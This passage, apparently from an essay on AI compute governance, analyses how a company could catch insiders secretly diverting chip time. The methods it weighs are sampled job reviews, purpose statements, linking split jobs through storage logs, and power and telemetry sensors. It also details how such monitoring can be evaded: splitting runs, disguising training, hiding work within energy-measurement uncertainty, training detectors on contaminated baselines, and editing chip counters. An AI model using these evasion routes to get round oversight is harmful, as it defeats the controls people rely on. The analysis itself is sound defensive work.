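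At 15 minutes each, 9,600 reviews would occupy 15 people full-time for a month. If each person costs $25,000 a month, the total is $375,000, about a quarter of 1% of what the chips cost over the same month at $2 per chip-hour. Reading the large jobs would add to the cost of review.

Sampling also works better than totals when an insider spreads a project over a long period. Drawing 2,900 samples from 19 million chip-hours means taking one for about every 6,600 chip-hours, so a 20,000 chip-hour project will be sampled about three times whether it runs for a month or a year. Spreading the work out delays discovery but doesn't make it less likely, however many jobs the insider divides it into.

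The 30% column is too optimistic for a project that runs as a single job. The formula treats every draw as an independent chance to recognise the false description, but reviewers who read the same convincing paragraph three times will probably reach the same conclusion each time. The chance of discovery may therefore never rise much above 30%, however many samples the auditor draws. An insider who splits the work into jobs with separate descriptions gives reviewers more chances, and they would need to examine at least nine such jobs to have a 95% chance of recognising at least one false description.

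The recognition rate therefore matters more than the sample size, and 30% is only a guess. A company could measure its own rate by planting jobs with false descriptions and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the rate is low, giving reviewers better evidence will help more than hiring more people to read descriptions.

### Asking for the purpose first

Part of that evidence could come from a short statement that researchers submit with each job. For example, they could state that the job will fine-tune a named model on a named dataset at four learning rates, use up to 37,000 chip-hours, and save four checkpoints and a table of scores. A reviewer can then check whether the job loaded that model, read that dataset and saved those files. A description such as "data quality tests" is too vague to check.

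Dated statements also make honest variation easier to explain. For the hypothetical team that might run its large test zero, one or two times, compute use had a standard deviation of about 33,000 chip-hours. By the 3.3 s rule, the budget comparison could therefore detect only undeclared workloads of about 108,000 chip-hours or more. Suppose the team instead records each decision as it is made, such as "large test unclear, repeating it with new settings, 40,000 more". If the usual difference between the restated plan and actual use is then 5,000 chip-hours, the threshold falls to about 16,500.

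The insider can still lie in the statement, but if they claim to have repeated the large test, colleagues on the team would expect to see a second set of results.

Statements about how compute was used need to be checked against independent evidence. In export control, Avellar and Grunewald rate comparing a customer's declared use of chips with its line of business as low in effectiveness, and auditing the capacity that cloud providers supply as medium. They also describe a 2026 indictment alleging that people put manufacturer's labels and serial numbers on non-working replica servers so that inspectors would find the expected machines. A compute reviewer who reads only a job's description and its author's summary of the results could be fooled in a similar way.

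Writing statements takes researchers' time. Users of Meta's larger cluster submit about 7,200 jobs a day. If each statement took two minutes to type, the total would be 240 hours a day, or the working day of 30 people. Requiring statements only for jobs that use at least a whole server would cut the total to less than 24 hours and still cover over 90% of chip time. AI agents could write statements for the jobs they launch, though someone would need to check that the statements are specific.

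Some research should be exempt from statements, because people need to try things they can't yet explain. A company could cap the capacity reserved for this work. If the cap were 2% of the fleet's capacity, divided equally among 50 teams, each team would get 28,800 chip-hours a month, which is far too little to train a large model but enough for the 20,000 chip-hour retraining job. To rule that out as well, the company would have to give each 2,000-chip team fewer than 28 chips' worth of exempt capacity, and even then an insider could save up over two months or borrow from another team. A cap can prevent large diversions without restricting research too much, but small ones still have to be found by sampling.

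### Work split into pieces

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) consider how a developer might split a large training run to stay below a legal reporting threshold. They call this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank transactions to avoid reports to the authorities. The developer might run the pieces one after another, each continuing from the last, or in parallel on different accounts. It might also disguise training as other work.

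Their method depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of the most advanced models.
- Providers record each workload's hardware, duration and network traffic.
- They know who their customers are.
- They report large workloads to one another or to a regulator, which at present happens only in part.
- The developer wants to finish within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years will be out of date.

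The software first labels each workload as training, potentially training or not training, based on limits for its total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers. A workload that exceeds any of the three limits counts as potentially training. The software then adds up each customer's potentially training workloads if they run in sequence, or if they run in parallel and exchange a lot of data. If the combined operations or speed are too high, an inspector investigates.

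Seferis and Fist argue that this would catch all three tactics, but they haven't tested it experimentally. Splitting a run into a sequence gains nothing if somebody adds up the pieces. A developer can disguise a run by adding fake activity, but can't remove the computing that training needs. Pieces that run in parallel normally have to exchange updates. Other researchers have cut this traffic by a factor of 500 for small models, but Seferis and Fist expect the remainder to be noticeable for a very large one. The method fails in one case they identify, when the pieces can train almost independently and be combined at the end.

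They accept many false alarms because few companies can afford such training, so inspectors would have few places to visit. That reasoning doesn't apply to a research cluster, where much of the work is training. They also suggest that a single workload deserves attention at 10²⁴ operations, or about 1.3 million chip-hours at the rate used earlier for a 10²⁶ run. The retraining job is 65 times smaller. They acknowledge that fine-tuning can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model whose files are public. An insider with access to the company's model files is in a similar position to someone using public ones.

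An AI developer can connect the pieces better than a cloud provider can. A job that continues from an earlier one must load the earlier job's checkpoint, and storage logs can show which job read which file. Software could use these logs to trace every model back through its earlier jobs and add up their chip-hours. Fifteen week-long jobs under different names would then appear as one project of about 20,000 chip-hours. This would need reliable file logs. The insider could interfere by copying checkpoints to another location, but the copying would also be logged unless the insider controlled the storage system too.

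### Measuring the chips from outside

All these reviews start from the job log, so they can't find work that is missing from it. To find that work, a company needs measurements that the log's administrator can't edit. Baker and colleagues outline three ways to use sensors outside the chips.

The first is to count the hours when chips are active and assume that declared jobs ran efficiently, using the conversion formula from the first section. Active hours are the easy part to measure because busy chips draw much more power than idle ones. In tests, idle A100 chips drew between 63 and 96 watts, while a fully busy A100 draws about 370. A power meter on each server could therefore provide the independent measure of idle time that the capacity comparison needs, but it would not reveal a second program running on a chip already assigned to another job.

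Baker and colleagues' second option is to estimate the number of operations from the energy used. One problem they leave unsolved is that energy per operation depends on the type of calculation, the numbers involved and the chip's speed. Each reading may therefore have several possible explanations, and the operator can pick a convenient one.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much that matters. If energy were the only limit, the largest amount of hidden work that a meter can't exclude would be:

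hidden operations = [declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) + uncertainty in idle energy] ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Even for one number format, the measured energy per declared operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The hidden operation that used the least energy took about 0.51 picojoules. The uncertainty alone therefore leaves enough energy for two hidden operations per declared one, although these also have to fit in the machine's free time.

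With both limits, hidden work could reach at most 1.16 times the machine's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster number format. This is a cautious upper bound, but in an actual test, hidden work took up 0.41 of the machine's capacity without pushing energy use above what an honest run might use. The bound falls to 0.059 if inspectors can rerun the declared work, know the chip's clock speed, and make further assumptions about the hidden work and idle power. If they don't know the clock speed, rerunning the declared work hardly lowers the bound.

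These figures are for single chips. If 0.059 held across the 100,000-chip fleet, it would equal about 4.2 million chip-hours a month, still more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. A company checking its own staff has some advantages over a treaty inspector, since it can fix the clock speed and rerun jobs whenever it likes. Even so, energy totals look like a poor way to find small workloads.

The third option is to compare power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. Baker and colleagues worry about how to establish the expected pattern and about whether someone could reproduce it while doing less of the declared work.

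In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a version of this on one H200 chip by clamping a sensor around its power supply. The detector was trained only on recordings of permitted work, in which the chip was either idle or doing inference (running a finished model). It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

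That is impressive for one chip, but a false alarm every 8.8 hours on each of 100,000 chips would mean about 270,000 a day. The true rate could be quite different, because Kimpson observed only one false alarm. A company could ignore alarms unless they persist or appear on several chips at once, but it might then miss small jobs.

The recordings of permitted work are the other weakness. If they omit a normal activity, the detector raises constant false alarms, so the problem is obvious. But if somebody runs training while the verifier is recording, the detector can learn to treat training as permitted and raise no alarm. Testing the detector on known training exposes some of these failures but not all.

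Meters for a whole data centre would be cheaper than a sensor on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues simulated using a meter that takes at least two readings a second to detect the regular rhythm of a large training run. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows. The most effective disguise hid 13% of runs for a day, but in small-scale tests it nearly doubled the compute needed. Ordinary inference with a regular rhythm, such as testing a model on thousands of questions in bulk, would also set off the alarm.

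All the successful tests looked for training where operators had declared something else. In a research cluster, the declared work includes training, so detecting more of it isn't suspicious. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which run a signal belongs to, and how large it is, would require the energy totals that they found so weak. Pattern detectors would be more useful on clusters that a company reserves for serving customers. But keeping those clusters free of training would mean researchers could no longer borrow the chips when customer demand is low.

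### What researchers would lose

Researchers have good reason to dislike much of this. Kokolis and colleagues write that Meta designed its research clusters to maximise productivity by giving people the chips they ask for "with no strings attached". If a reviewer must approve every job first, a ten-minute experiment can be delayed by two days. Other teams would probably use the chips in the meantime, so the loss would mostly be researchers' time and momentum, which chip-hour accounts don't measure.

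Most of the delay is avoidable, though. Sampling happens after a job has started, so it doesn't delay the start. A job that needs a thousand chips for a month usually takes long enough to prepare that a second person can read its plan in the meantime. Advance approval could be limited to jobs of that size and to any job that opens the files of the company's best model. A small hidden job may then finish before anyone looks at it.

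People may also stop proposing ideas that sound foolish. A researcher who has to explain every experiment in writing will be tempted to choose ones that are easy to justify, and a record of failed runs could be used against them when they seek promotion. Nobody can reliably estimate the value of the ideas lost this way, but it could be many times the reviewers' salaries. It would help if reviewers checked only whether each job matched its description, passed without comment any experiment that failed as described, and did not share what they learned with the managers who assess performance.

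Confidentiality is harder to protect. A complete set of purpose statements would be a guide to the company's research, which would be valuable to a competitor. Sensors are also a risk, because researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out the structure of the models running on them. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it, so expense is no obstacle. They suggest several ways to limit the exposure of stored data, including encrypting it, deleting it after a few days, and keeping only a random sample. But if the company deletes its evidence after a few days, reviewers can't go back over a project that has been running slowly for a year. A reasonable compromise would be to keep file histories and job totals for longer than the underlying data.

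Reviewers will also suspect some honest people. If they wrongly doubt 1% of honest jobs, 9,600 reviews a month would produce 96 false suspicions. In a month when an insider runs the 20,000 chip-hour project as several separately described jobs, the reviewers would recognise it about three times, so about 97% of their suspicions would still be wrong. In most months there would be no such project to find, and all of their suspicions would be wrong.

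The reviewer should therefore respond to a flag with a question rather than an accusation. The reviewer then has to check the answer against files and results, or an insider could deflect the question as Charles Parks did. Ninety-six short conversations a month is a small burden for a company with 100,000 chips, unless reviewers keep questioning the same few people whose work is unusual.

### How much of the data already exists

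Supporters of closer accounting can reply that companies already collect much of the data it needs, including the scheduler's log. Seferis and Fist point out that cloud providers also measure network traffic and energy use to maintain their equipment, and that some record how busy each chip is.

More detailed readings need not slow a workload down. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine counters that every Nvidia GPU has had since the Pascal generation, including power, temperature and memory use. Reading them once a second has no measurable effect on the workload. By contrast, one tool that examines a program's activity in depth adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the program's running time, so it is suitable only for short spot checks.

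This reply is convincing for some measures. A company could already rank its jobs by size or draw a random sample of chip-hours using only the scheduler's database. Adding up split workloads would take more effort, because someone would have to connect the scheduler's records with the storage logs.

The chips' own counters are less reliable for detecting unrecorded work because they report through software that an administrator can alter. They are good evidence of what an ordinary researcher ran, but whoever runs the cluster could falsify them. Outside sensors would fix that, but someone has to buy, install and guard them.

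Existing data doesn't show what a workload was for. Seferis and Fist note that cloud providers don't collect customers' code, training data or settings, because doing so would violate customers' privacy. A developer has all of these for its own jobs, often scattered across different systems, but they show only what a program did, not why someone ran it. Researchers would have to record the reason, and most of the burden on research comes from asking them to do so.
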